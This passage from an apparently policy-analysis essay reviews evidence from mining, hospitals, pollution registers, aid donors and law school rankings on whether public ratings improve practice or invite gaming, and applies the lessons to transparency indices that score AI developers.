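Both safety measures in the study by Christensen and colleagues have weaknesses. Inspectors write the citations, so a company can't improve its record just by describing itself better. But an inspector who knows that a serious citation will reach investors may hesitate to write one. Companies don't have to include minor citations in their financial reports, so if inspectors had been downgrading serious breaches, minor citations should have become more common. Christensen and colleagues found no such increase, but inspectors could still have left some breaches uncited.

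The new rule gave mine operators little new reason to hide non-fatal injuries, although they report these to the agency themselves and could have hidden some. The rule concerned citations and deaths, and companies did not have to list other injuries in their financial reports. Safer mines are also a simpler explanation for the whole result than inspectors becoming more lenient towards these companies while the companies reported fewer of their injuries.

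Another possible explanation is that the disaster itself affected large, well-known companies more than small private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at what happened after Congress passed a 2006 mine-safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups reacted to that law in the same way. They had also followed similar trends from 2000 until the new rule took effect. These checks don't rule out every other explanation, but they are stronger than those the Wisconsin researchers could make with 24 publicly rated hospitals.

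The pressure may have come from investors. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company announced an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the researchers worked, reports that fund ownership fell more than twice as much after these announcements as when the danger appeared only on the agency's website. Funds committed to socially responsible investing reacted most strongly.

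But the link from investors to safer mines is an inference. Executives also had to certify the reports that contained their safety records, and some may have paid attention to those records for the first time, while others may have been embarrassed by them. Christensen and colleagues discuss these possibilities too, and the fall in injuries is consistent with any of these explanations.

This study is encouraging for transparency indices because moving existing facts to a more prominent place seems to have changed practice. Much of what an AI index publishes is also available elsewhere, scattered across system cards and company websites. But the facts about mines came from inspectors, while most facts in an AI index come from the developers.

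### Companies' response to environmental ratings

Mining companies had to publish individual citations, but nobody gave them an overall grade. Environmental ratings are more like the grades, such as a B or an F, that private organisations give AI developers. KLD Research & Analytics was an early agency that rated large American companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. Companies didn't apply for a rating, so there is less risk of bias from companies volunteering to be rated.

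Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or stood to gain more by doing so. KLD had begun rating many more companies, so they could compare newly rated companies with unrated ones. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the rest.

The outcome measured was pollution, which is closer to safety than to disclosure. But factories estimate their own toxic releases, so a company under pressure from a bad rating could lower its reported figures either by emitting less or by choosing a more favourable method of estimating.

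Sharkey and Bromley also studied KLD's ratings and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Chicago Booth reports that they followed companies in industries such as chemicals, mining and electricity, including some that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 and some that stayed unrated. Being rated prompted companies to cut their toxic emissions, whatever rating they received. Sharkey and Bromley also examined whether companies behaved differently when KLD rated more of their competitors.

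If companies improve mainly in response to poor ratings, as Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest, the likely cause is embarrassment or fear of losing investors. If they improve whatever their rating, knowing that somebody is watching may be enough. Both explanations could be true, but an index would be more useful if the second is, because it could then influence companies in the middle of the table as well as those at the bottom.

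A good rating could also make a company complacent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. Part of any such decline could be the reverse of the hospital example above, since an exceptionally good year is likely to be followed by an ordinary one. But if the effect is real, an index could improve the worst companies while making the best ones complacent, and researchers who looked only at the average might find no effect.

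### Aid donors that became more transparent

The closest precedent for the Stanford index is probably the Aid Transparency Index. Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, uses it to rank governments and international bodies on what they disclose about the aid they give. The non-profit has no power over these organisations, some of which spend billions of dollars a year.

Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, used data from 2006 to 2013 to compare donors' transparency before and after the index began to include them. They also carried out more than 150 interviews between 2010 and 2017. They concluded that the index changed some donors' behaviour, mainly through its effect on officials. Staff learned from being assessed, came to see openness as part of doing their job well, and didn't want to do worse than their counterparts at other agencies.

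The interviews help because the statistics alone can't show why a donor became more open. Governments were making international promises about aid transparency in the same period, and a donor might have published more because of those promises. Officials who say the ranking helped them win an argument inside their agency provide more direct evidence, although officials don't always know, or admit, why their agency changed a policy.

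This study measured disclosure. Outsiders can check what a donor has published, so the measure depends less on the donor's own description than a measure of effort would. The study doesn't show that aid reached more people or that donors wasted less of it. More disclosure can reasonably count as a success for a transparency index if disclosure was its goal. Using this result to argue that ranking AI developers makes their models safer would require separate evidence that disclosure leads to safer models.

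### The dispute over restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For many years, the best-known evidence that publication improves practice came from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, based on inspectors' scores, and having them display the grades in their windows. An A required at least 90 points out of 100.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants, and that customers became more sensitive to hygiene. It also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California between 1995 and 1999, and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. It argued that restaurants must have become cleaner, because customers moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones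 couldn't account for the whole fall.

The higher inspection scores are not strong evidence by themselves. As Christensen and colleagues note, Jin and Leslie found that inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the result. A kitchen that would have scored 89 before might now score 90 without being any cleaner. The fall in hospital admissions is much more persuasive because neither the restaurants nor their inspectors recorded those figures.

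Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that the law requires doctors and laboratories to report. With these improvements to the data and methods, they no longer found the 20% reduction.

Their explanation is that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state before the grades appeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Los Angeles and the rest of California each normally have 100 admissions per million people. An outbreak raises the Los Angeles figure to 125, then ends, and the figure returns to 100 in the year the county introduces grades. Admissions in Los Angeles have fallen by 20% while those elsewhere haven't changed, so the grades appear to have worked.

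To test this, the researchers applied the same method to other counties in Southern California, as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading, but the method showed the same apparent benefit there. Something other than restaurant grades reduced illness in those counties, and it could easily have done the same in Los Angeles.

The reanalysis removes the main evidence that the grades made people safer, but it doesn't prove that they were useless. They may have made some kitchens cleaner without preventing enough serious illness to show up in hospital records. Jin and Leslie had an independently measured outcome that mattered to the public, which most studies of disclosure lack. Their result still failed because trends in Los Angeles and the rest of the state already differed before grading began.

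The mine study was better protected from this mistake because it had about ten years of earlier data, thousands of mines in each group, and a previous reform on which to test its method. Los Angeles was a single county, so one unusual event could distort the comparison.

### Which conditions seem to matter

Restaurants aside, the studies share several features that might explain why organisations improved. The researchers tested some of these explanations directly, but most are plausible inferences.

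| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People are likely to see the information | Mines improved after their records moved to financial reports; low-scoring hospitals improved more with a public report than a private one | Tested, with a clearer result for mines |
| Organisations can afford to improve | Companies with cheaper ways to cut pollution were expected to respond more to a poor rating | Tested by comparing companies |
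| Readers can easily compare results | The Wisconsin report listed hospitals in order and highlighted the best | Inferred |
| The audience can do something | Investors sold shares in mining companies; aid officials cared about their peers' opinion | Partly tested, since researchers observed the reactions but not their effect on practice |
| Outsiders supply or check the data | Inspectors cited mines; the state held hospitals' records | Inferred |
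| Organisations expect another report | Wisconsin hospitals thought the Alliance would rate them again | Inferred |

Hibbard and colleagues consider three features of a public report necessary for hospitals to respond: wide distribution, a format that makes the best and worst performers obvious, and the expectation of another report. They studied only one public report, which had all three, so they couldn't tell which mattered. Earlier laboratory studies had shown that people make more use of ratings that are easy to read, but not that hospitals respond more to them. The Alliance didn't publish a second report during the two-year follow-up, so the expectation of one may have been enough for a while, though hospitals would presumably stop worrying if it never came.

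A ranking isn't always necessary. The mining companies reported their citations in a standard form, and nobody ranked them. In both the mining and Wisconsin hospital cases, the published information covered specific failures that a reader could compare between organisations. This suggests that the choice of facts matters more than whether an index uses them to rank organisations, but no study compared a ranking with an unranked list of the same facts.

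Publication can change practice even when the audience is small or isn't made up of customers. Hospitals responded even though they didn't lose patients, and aid agencies responded to the opinion of other aid professionals. For an AI developer, the audience that matters might be the researchers it wants to hire. An index could therefore have some influence even if few members of the public have heard of it, as long as the right few hundred people read it.

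Organisations also need to know what to fix. Many of the low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin identified bleeding after birth as a major cause of their poor results, and there were established ways to reduce it. The physician groups in the Commonwealth Fund summary said they could act on only some of the measures published about them and had to set priorities. A developer can publish a whistleblowing policy within weeks of losing a point for not having one, but losing marks for lacking an adequate plan to control very advanced AI will not show it how to make one.

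Outside inspection is the condition that matters most for AI, but the evidence for it is indirect. Inspectors visited every mine, whether or not its record appeared in financial reports, so the study can't show what effect publication would have had without inspections. If mining companies had written their own citations, as AI developers write most of their own safety records, the easiest way to improve a record would have been to write fewer citations.

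The table is also a poor guide to designing a new scheme, because it covers mostly successes. A feature that successful schemes share explains little if unsuccessful ones had it too. Report cards for American heart surgeons and star ratings for English hospitals also gave the public results they could compare, but researchers have long argued over whether patients benefited or doctors and managers only learned to produce better figures.

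## Studies in which organisations improved their record but not their practice

A hospital can lower its death rate by treating patients better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Anyone who sees only the published rate can't tell which it did. Transparency indices have the same problem, because an organisation can raise its score in at least three ways without making its practice safer.

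One way an organisation can improve its record without improving its practice is decoupling, when its work doesn't match its policies. An AI developer could announce that its safety team must approve every release, then release models without waiting for the team. Another is selective disclosure, when everything an organisation publishes is true but it leaves out what matters most, such as its most worrying test results. An organisation can also move effort from work that nobody measures to work that earns points. If engineers stop watching for misuse to write a longer system card, the card gets better but the public may be less safe. People often call all of this gaming, though only some of it is dishonest.

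### Chemical companies that adopted a code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes listing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

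In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry, so that a company couldn't look good just by being small or making a clean product.

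Companies in the programme were dirtier than comparable companies outside it, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safest to conclude that membership brought no detectable improvement, without claiming that it made companies worse.

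This is consistent with decoupling, and King and Lenox suggest that poor performers may have joined to protect their reputations. But they acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or improved in areas that emissions data don't cover, such as worker safety.

An index that gave a point for adopting the codes or employing the specialists would have favoured the dirtier companies. The AI Safety Index gives credit for signing the EU's code of practice, which is a reasonable measure of commitment but weak evidence of safety. The same is true of employing safety staff, because a developer can give existing engineers a new job title. A list of the releases that the safety team delayed or changed would be more informative.

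Nick Basta writes in *Chemical Processing* that Responsible Care later added compulsory auditing. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, outsiders with emissions data helped to improve a scheme under which companies had been free to grade themselves.

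### The Toxics Release Inventory

King and Lenox took their emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1987, manufacturing facilities with at least ten full-time staff have had to report their releases of listed chemicals each year. They must report a chemical if they make or process 25,000 pounds of it, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The inventory doesn't limit emissions, so any effect it has must come from people seeing the figures.

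King and Lenox found that the chemical industry's total reported emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996. Supporters of disclosure often cite results like this one, which has no comparison group because all large facilities had to start reporting at the same time. Congress also strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could account for some of the fall.

There is better evidence that individual companies respond to attention. The studies of KLD's environmental ratings found that companies cut their reported toxic emissions after being rated. In the chemical industry, companies that polluted heavily for their size and sector improved fastest the following year. King and Lenox think pressure from managers and outsiders could explain this, but poor performers may also have had cheaper improvements available or been recovering from one unusually bad year.

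These results all depend on figures the facilities supplied. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the chemical concentrations recorded by the EPA's air monitors. When companies reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always record similar drops.

A mismatch between the inventory and monitor readings doesn't prove that a company lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report, and wind affects their readings. The reporting rules can create a mismatch too. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it into the air. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, which is below the reporting threshold, and releases 3,800. The inventory could then show a fall of 4,000 pounds when releases fell by only 200.

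De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported emissions. In many large sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If monitor readings follow a pattern like this, honest emissions reports should too, whereas guessed or invented numbers often don't. The check needs many comparable numbers, so it would be of little use for the few that AI developers publish.

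Reported figures can also simply be wrong. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *EPA Toxic Release Inventory (Data Quality)* describes sudden tenfold changes and identical amounts that seemed to move from one reporting category to another. The EPA looks for errors such as a facility repeating the same quantities for more than two years (EPA, *TRI Data Quality*), but its occasional site surveys were voluntary and confidential (EPA, *TRI Data Quality Reports*). In 2019 the agency's inspector general found that the public figures for sewage treatment works were inaccurate (infoDOCKET, *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert*, 2019). Errors can also make a polluter look worse than it is. ProPublica found that an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland didn't exist.

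Reviewers who score evaluations for an AI index should therefore look for an outside measurement of what the developer measured. If a developer reports that attacks on its model succeed half as often as last year, but an independent tester runs the same attacks on both years' versions and finds almost no change, the reviewers should score the tester's result and ask the developer to explain the difference.

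### Publishing the less harmful part

A company can also mislead people with accurate figures. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used estimates from Trucost, a research firm that works out which kinds of environmental damage each company causes and what each kind costs society. The measure compares how many of these a company discloses with how much of the damage they represent:

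Selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage they represent

Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway company with 27 relevant pollutants. It appears very open because it discloses 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. Its score is therefore 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means a company discloses mainly its less harmful effects.

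The same calculation would work for AI evaluations. Suppose an index lists ten subjects that developers should test, and experts give biological weapons and loss of control together half the total weight. A developer that publishes results on only the other eight would earn 80% in a simple count but 50% in a weighted one. Its selective disclosure score would be 0.30, the same as the railway's.

The formula gives a score of zero both to companies that disclose nothing and to companies that disclose everything. Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they excluded the companies that disclosed nothing, but an index would need to show the amount disclosed next to the selective disclosure score, because a developer could otherwise improve its score by withdrawing all its results.

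The study also found evidence that scrutiny reduces selective disclosure. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms of openness. The researchers measured this exposure partly by each country's number of environmental groups per million people and the strength of its civil liberties. A plausible explanation is that heavy polluters expect campaigners to notice what they leave out. However, countries with many environmental groups differ from others in many ways that might also explain the result, and Trucost estimated most of the damage from companies' revenue in each industry rather than measuring it.

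For AI, this suggests that an index will work better where critics know enough to spot an omission. OpenAI had published a list of the risk tiers it would assign, so the Midas Project could point out that OpenAI's system cards lacked them.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Early studies of New York's report cards found large improvements in care.

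New York and Pennsylvania adjusted surgeons' death rates for how ill their patients were, but surgeons know of risks that the data don't show. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients who look equally ill in the state's records. In fact, 80 have a 1% risk of dying and 20 have a 10% risk, so she can expect 2.8 deaths. If she replaces ten of the high-risk patients with low-risk ones, she can expect 1.9. Her expected death rate falls by about a third, although she operates no better than before.

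Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, including those who had no surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients could not affect who was in the group. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and used the cost of patients' hospital care in the previous year as one measure of how ill they were.

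| Measure | Change in New York and Pennsylvania, relative to other states |
| --- | --- |
| How ill bypass patients were before surgery | Fell by about 4% to 5% |
| How ill heart attack patients were beforehand | No fall |
| Deaths within a year of bypass surgery | Fell by about one percentage point |
| Deaths within a year of a heart attack | Rose by about 0.45 percentage points, but the evidence is marginal |
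| Return to hospital with heart failure, among sicker heart attack patients | Rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4% |

The report cards seemed to save lives when only people who had surgery were counted, but not when everyone who might have needed it was included. In that wider group, sicker patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

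The one clear benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where care may have been better. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run, but caution that the long-run effects could be positive, since their data cover at most four years of each programme. Previous hospital bills are also a crude measure of illness, but the surgeons' survey answers and the different trends among surgery and heart attack patients both point to patient selection.

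AI developers also choose which users and models their records cover. A developer could lower its count of misuse by refusing to serve biologists and security researchers, including those doing useful defensive work. It could document its public models thoroughly and publish nothing about riskier ones that only its staff use. The solution is to start, as Dranove and colleagues did, with everyone or everything at risk. Those compiling an index could ask each developer for evaluations of every model above a certain size, whether it is used inside or outside the company, and count the missing evaluations.

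### Star ratings for English hospitals

From 2001 the British government gave each public health organisation in England a star rating based on about 50 measures, with a few key targets mattering most. Managers with poor results risked their jobs and reputations. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with evidence from audits, inspections and surveys.

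| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but even the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
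| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment | Almost nobody was waiting that long by March 2003 | Spot checks at 41 organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three |

Some of the harm came from shifting effort to work that was measured. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The ratings could also miss serious problems, since researchers found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

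But some of England's improvement was real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without published star ratings. In March 2003, between 10% and 22% of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year, while England reported almost none. Bevan (2009) argues in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that targets led to real improvements in care. In an LSE account of Bevan's research, the journalist Nicholas Timmins also says there is "no doubt" that the approach worked in England.

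Patient surveys suggest that emergency departments got faster, but that official figures overstated how many patients left within four hours. In 2002–03, 69% of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, and two years later 77% said so. Hospitals didn't control those answers, so the improvement was probably real. But the official figure for the later year was 96%. Some patients may have misremembered, though there is no obvious reason why their memories would have improved between the surveys.

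The star ratings also carried much stronger penalties than a private index can impose. Both the improvement and the gaming might therefore be smaller among AI developers, unless customers or governments begin to rely on the scores.

An index could announce the subjects it covers but choose some of the detailed questions only after the cut-off date, which would make it harder for developers to concentrate on measured work. Developers might know, for example, that the index covers monitoring for misuse, but not whether it will examine response times, staffing or the handling of appeals. This would be less fair to developers with few staff to answer unexpected questions. It would still be useful for a small part of the score, because a developer that did well on the announced questions and badly on the others could be suspected of concentrating on what it expected to be measured.

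### Law schools that couldn't ignore a ranking

Decoupling requires an organisation to satisfy outsiders while protecting its ordinary work from their influence. In *The discipline of rankings*, Sauder and Espeland studied how law schools responded to the U.S. News & World Report ranking and concluded that the schools couldn't keep its influence out. The researchers had been collecting qualitative evidence on rankings since 2003 (Obermann Center, 2013). Such evidence can show how a ranking changes decisions, but not how much better or worse legal education became.

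ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?* gives self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration as two reasons why rankings have so much influence. A ranking can be self-fulfilling if, for instance, a school that drops a few places attracts weaker applicants and then drops further. Commensuration means expressing different qualities on one scale, so that a school known for training public defenders and one known for corporate law differ only by a number.

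One school can rise in the rankings only if another falls. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* (2009), an article on the research, says that this competition leads schools to spend heavily on better numbers whether or not the spending improves education. Schools also took advantage of loose definitions. A graduate's job in a beauty salon counted the same as one at a law firm until U.S. News and the American Bar Association tightened the reporting rules. In GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder called this "a continual game" and expected schools to find new methods.

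Developers could easily game the share of staff who work on safety in this way, because it has no agreed definition. If one developer counted its content moderators, its rivals would rank lower unless they did the same. A tighter definition would help for a while. Awarding points for meeting a fixed standard, instead of for outranking other developers, would also reduce the pressure to copy a rival's way of counting.

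### How counting incidents can discourage reporting

Incident findings are especially vulnerable to gaming, because the developer often decides whether anyone learns of an incident. None of these studies measured whether a ranking reduced incident reporting, but Bevan and Hood describe how it could. Some organisations report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, for example, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. Bevan and Hood argue that under a system of targets, honest organisations learn that they lose out by not gaming, and some begin to game.

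A simple calculation shows how large the penalty for hiding an incident has to be. Suppose an index deducts R points for an incident that a developer reports and H points for one that it hides and an outsider discovers. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding the incident costs p × H points on average. Reporting is the better choice for the developer's score only if:

R < p × H

Suppose an index deducts one point for any known incident, and outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents. An organisation then loses one point by reporting an incident and an average of 0.2 points by hiding it. To make reporting worthwhile, the index would have to deduct more than five points for each hidden incident that is discovered. The true figure would be higher, because reporting can also bring lawsuits and bad headlines. It would be easier to deduct nothing for prompt reporting, so that any penalty for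 hiding an incident gives organisations a reason to report it.

Penalties for hiding incidents can't help when a developer barely monitors its models, because it will have few incidents to report, however honest it is. In this invented example, two developers have the same number of incidents and report every one they find. Outsiders then discover a fifth of the incidents that each developer missed.

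| | Monitors closely | Monitors little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 40 |
| Found and reported by the developer | 30 | 5 |
| Missed by the developer but discovered by outsiders | 2 | 7 |
| Known incidents | 32 | 12 |
| Share of known incidents that the developer reported | 94% | 42% |

Counting known incidents makes the careful developer look almost three times worse. Scoring the share of those incidents that the developer reported reverses the result and gives developers a reason to improve their monitoring. This measure has weaknesses, since outsiders may watch one developer more closely than another, and a developer could raise its share by reporting trivial incidents. The index could reduce the second problem by counting only incidents above a set severity. It could still deduct points when a known fault that a developer failed to fix causes another incident.

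## What AI developers did after being scored and after publishing

Researchers have had decades to study how hospitals and factories respond to publication, but Stanford's index has scored AI developers only since October 2023. Its average score rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of this movement came from changes in which companies the Stanford team scored and how it collected the evidence, so the averages alone don't show that developers became more open and then less open.

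### Why scores rose in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, so easier criteria can't explain the rise in scores. The main change was that developers supplied evidence in 2024, whereas in 2023 the Stanford team had searched for public information itself. The team asked 19 developers to report on every indicator, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Their reports, which the team then published, could include information that the companies had never made public.

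On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. Some of it did not meet the standard for a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the total rise. The other seven points could have come from public information that the team's search had missed, from newer models or from the change in which companies were scored.

The new disclosures are good evidence that an index can change what AI developers publish. AI21 Labs released its first model card, for Jurassic-2, during the process, and its score rose from 25 to 75. Aleph Alpha and Stability AI made significant changes to their existing cards. Six companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and they are unlikely to have all done so in the same few months without being asked.

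Other disclosures were minor. OpenAI's only new one was that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-generated content. The average score on indicators about data workers rose from 17% to 50%, but several companies earned these points by stating that they used no outside workers. Without those companies, the average was 36%.

It is less clear whether the companies were responding to the ranking or to the questionnaire. Six of the 14 had never been in the index, and they averaged 57.5 points, only one point less than the eight returning companies. If a public score in 2023 had made companies more transparent, those eight should have been well ahead. The comparison is rough, because the newcomers could read the 2023 results too. Half of the newcomers also released open models, compared with three of the eight, and open models tend to raise scores. Even so, the comparison suggests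 that the questionnaire mattered more than having been ranked before.

Customers may also have contributed. Some developers told the Stanford team that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. The index gave these developers a standard way to answer, but they might have disclosed some of the same facts without it.

### Why scores fell in 2025

In 2025 the Stanford team changed the indicators, the companies and, in some cases, who wrote the report. Narrower comparisons of the published scores can separate the effects of some of these changes.

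| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies scored in each year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Almost two thirds of the fall in the average score from 2024 to 2025 disappears when only companies scored in both years are compared. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 points in 2024, while the four that joined, including xAI and DeepSeek, averaged 21.5. Most of the remaining fall disappears when Anthropic and Mistral, whose 2025 reports the Stanford team had to write, are also excluded. The other seven companies scored almost as well as before, although the criteria were often stricter.

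But that steady average combines large gains and losses. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other five companies all fell. The six companies with scores from all three editions have nearly swapped places:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
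| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Companies with low scores in 2023 improved, and the scores of those with high ones fell. Poor ratings may have embarrassed companies into improving and good ones may have made them complacent, or the changes may only reflect the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Six companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

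The clearest evidence of a retreat comes from indicators whose wording did not change. Wan and colleagues give several examples of companies that disclosed less on these indicators in 2025 than in 2024. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but later named no provider. AI21 Labs had disclosed how much data it trained on (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text) but later gave no figure. Meta had disclosed the number and type of its chips but later gave only the type and the total hours of use. Stricter scoring can't explain these changes, though in each case the company was describing a newer model.

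AI21 Labs also shows that disclosures prompted by an index may not last. In 2024 it published a previously unreleased estimate of the carbon emissions from training its model. For its next flagship model, it gave no figure and instead referred readers to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes.

Commercial pressure is a likely reason for these retreats. Wan and colleagues link them to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. On 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to say little about their training data. A few points in a ranking are a weak incentive by comparison.

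Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. This drop suggests that the ranking did not put much pressure on companies.

### Changes that people credit to an index

Companies seldom explain why they changed their practices, and they may have had several reasons. The people who run an index know more than most outsiders about how companies responded, but they have an interest in believing their work matters. Their claims vary a good deal in strength.

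| Change | Who credits an index | Evidence that the index caused it | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New disclosures in the 2024 reports | Bommasani and colleagues | Strong for the request to report, weak for the ranking | Customers' requests |
| More companies describing how they protect model weights | Wan and colleagues | Moderate | Earlier promises to the White House |
| Discussions about safety inside companies | Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute | Weak | Incidents and new laws |
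| Fuller safety frameworks | Nobody | Weak | Legal deadlines in the United States and EU |
| OpenAI's publication of its whistleblowing policy | Nobody | Weak | Press reports |

The claim about model weights is based on two counts. The study of the White House commitments found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights. In the 2025 Stanford index, eight of 13 companies earned the point for describing their protections. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the difference overstates the change. But Wan and colleagues, who were well placed to observe the index's effects, say that it led some companies to make new disclosures.

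Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it, compared with little or no interest at first. Replies from five of the nine companies show some willingness to engage, but not that any company changed a safety practice because of the survey. Companies also had an incentive to reply, because answering the survey earns credit in the index.

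New laws explain the fuller safety frameworks at least as well as the AI Safety Index does. The Future of Life Institute itself observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google's framework now covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice lists as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues attribute this change to the code. The institute's reviewers then gave Google credit for the addition, so regulation probably led to a better assessment in this case.

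The best-known case of a company publishing its whistleblowing policy also predates most of the pressure from indices. The AI Safety Index for summer 2025 found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and that it did so only after journalists revealed the restrictive non-disparagement terms it imposed on departing staff. Stanford added an indicator on whistleblower protection in 2025, so it has no earlier scores to compare. For policies published since then, California's law is a strong alternative explanation to the indices, because it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

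An index could still change companies' practices indirectly by influencing the law. Wan and colleagues say that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the 2023 index. One of the index's leaders also helped write the EU's code of practice. The 2025 indicators on training data match the summary that the EU now requires, so the Stanford team expects scores on them to rise, though any rise would be mostly because of the law. The team's prediction remains untested, since Exame was still describing the 2025 edition as the current one in October 2026.

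### A comparison from face recognition

Neither the Stanford index nor the AI Safety Index compares scored developers with similar unscored ones. An audit of face-recognition systems comes closest to doing so, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a model for their own comparison of repeat and first-time companies.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that they made far more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, with the most for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for this group was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, similar to the original three companies' rates before publication.

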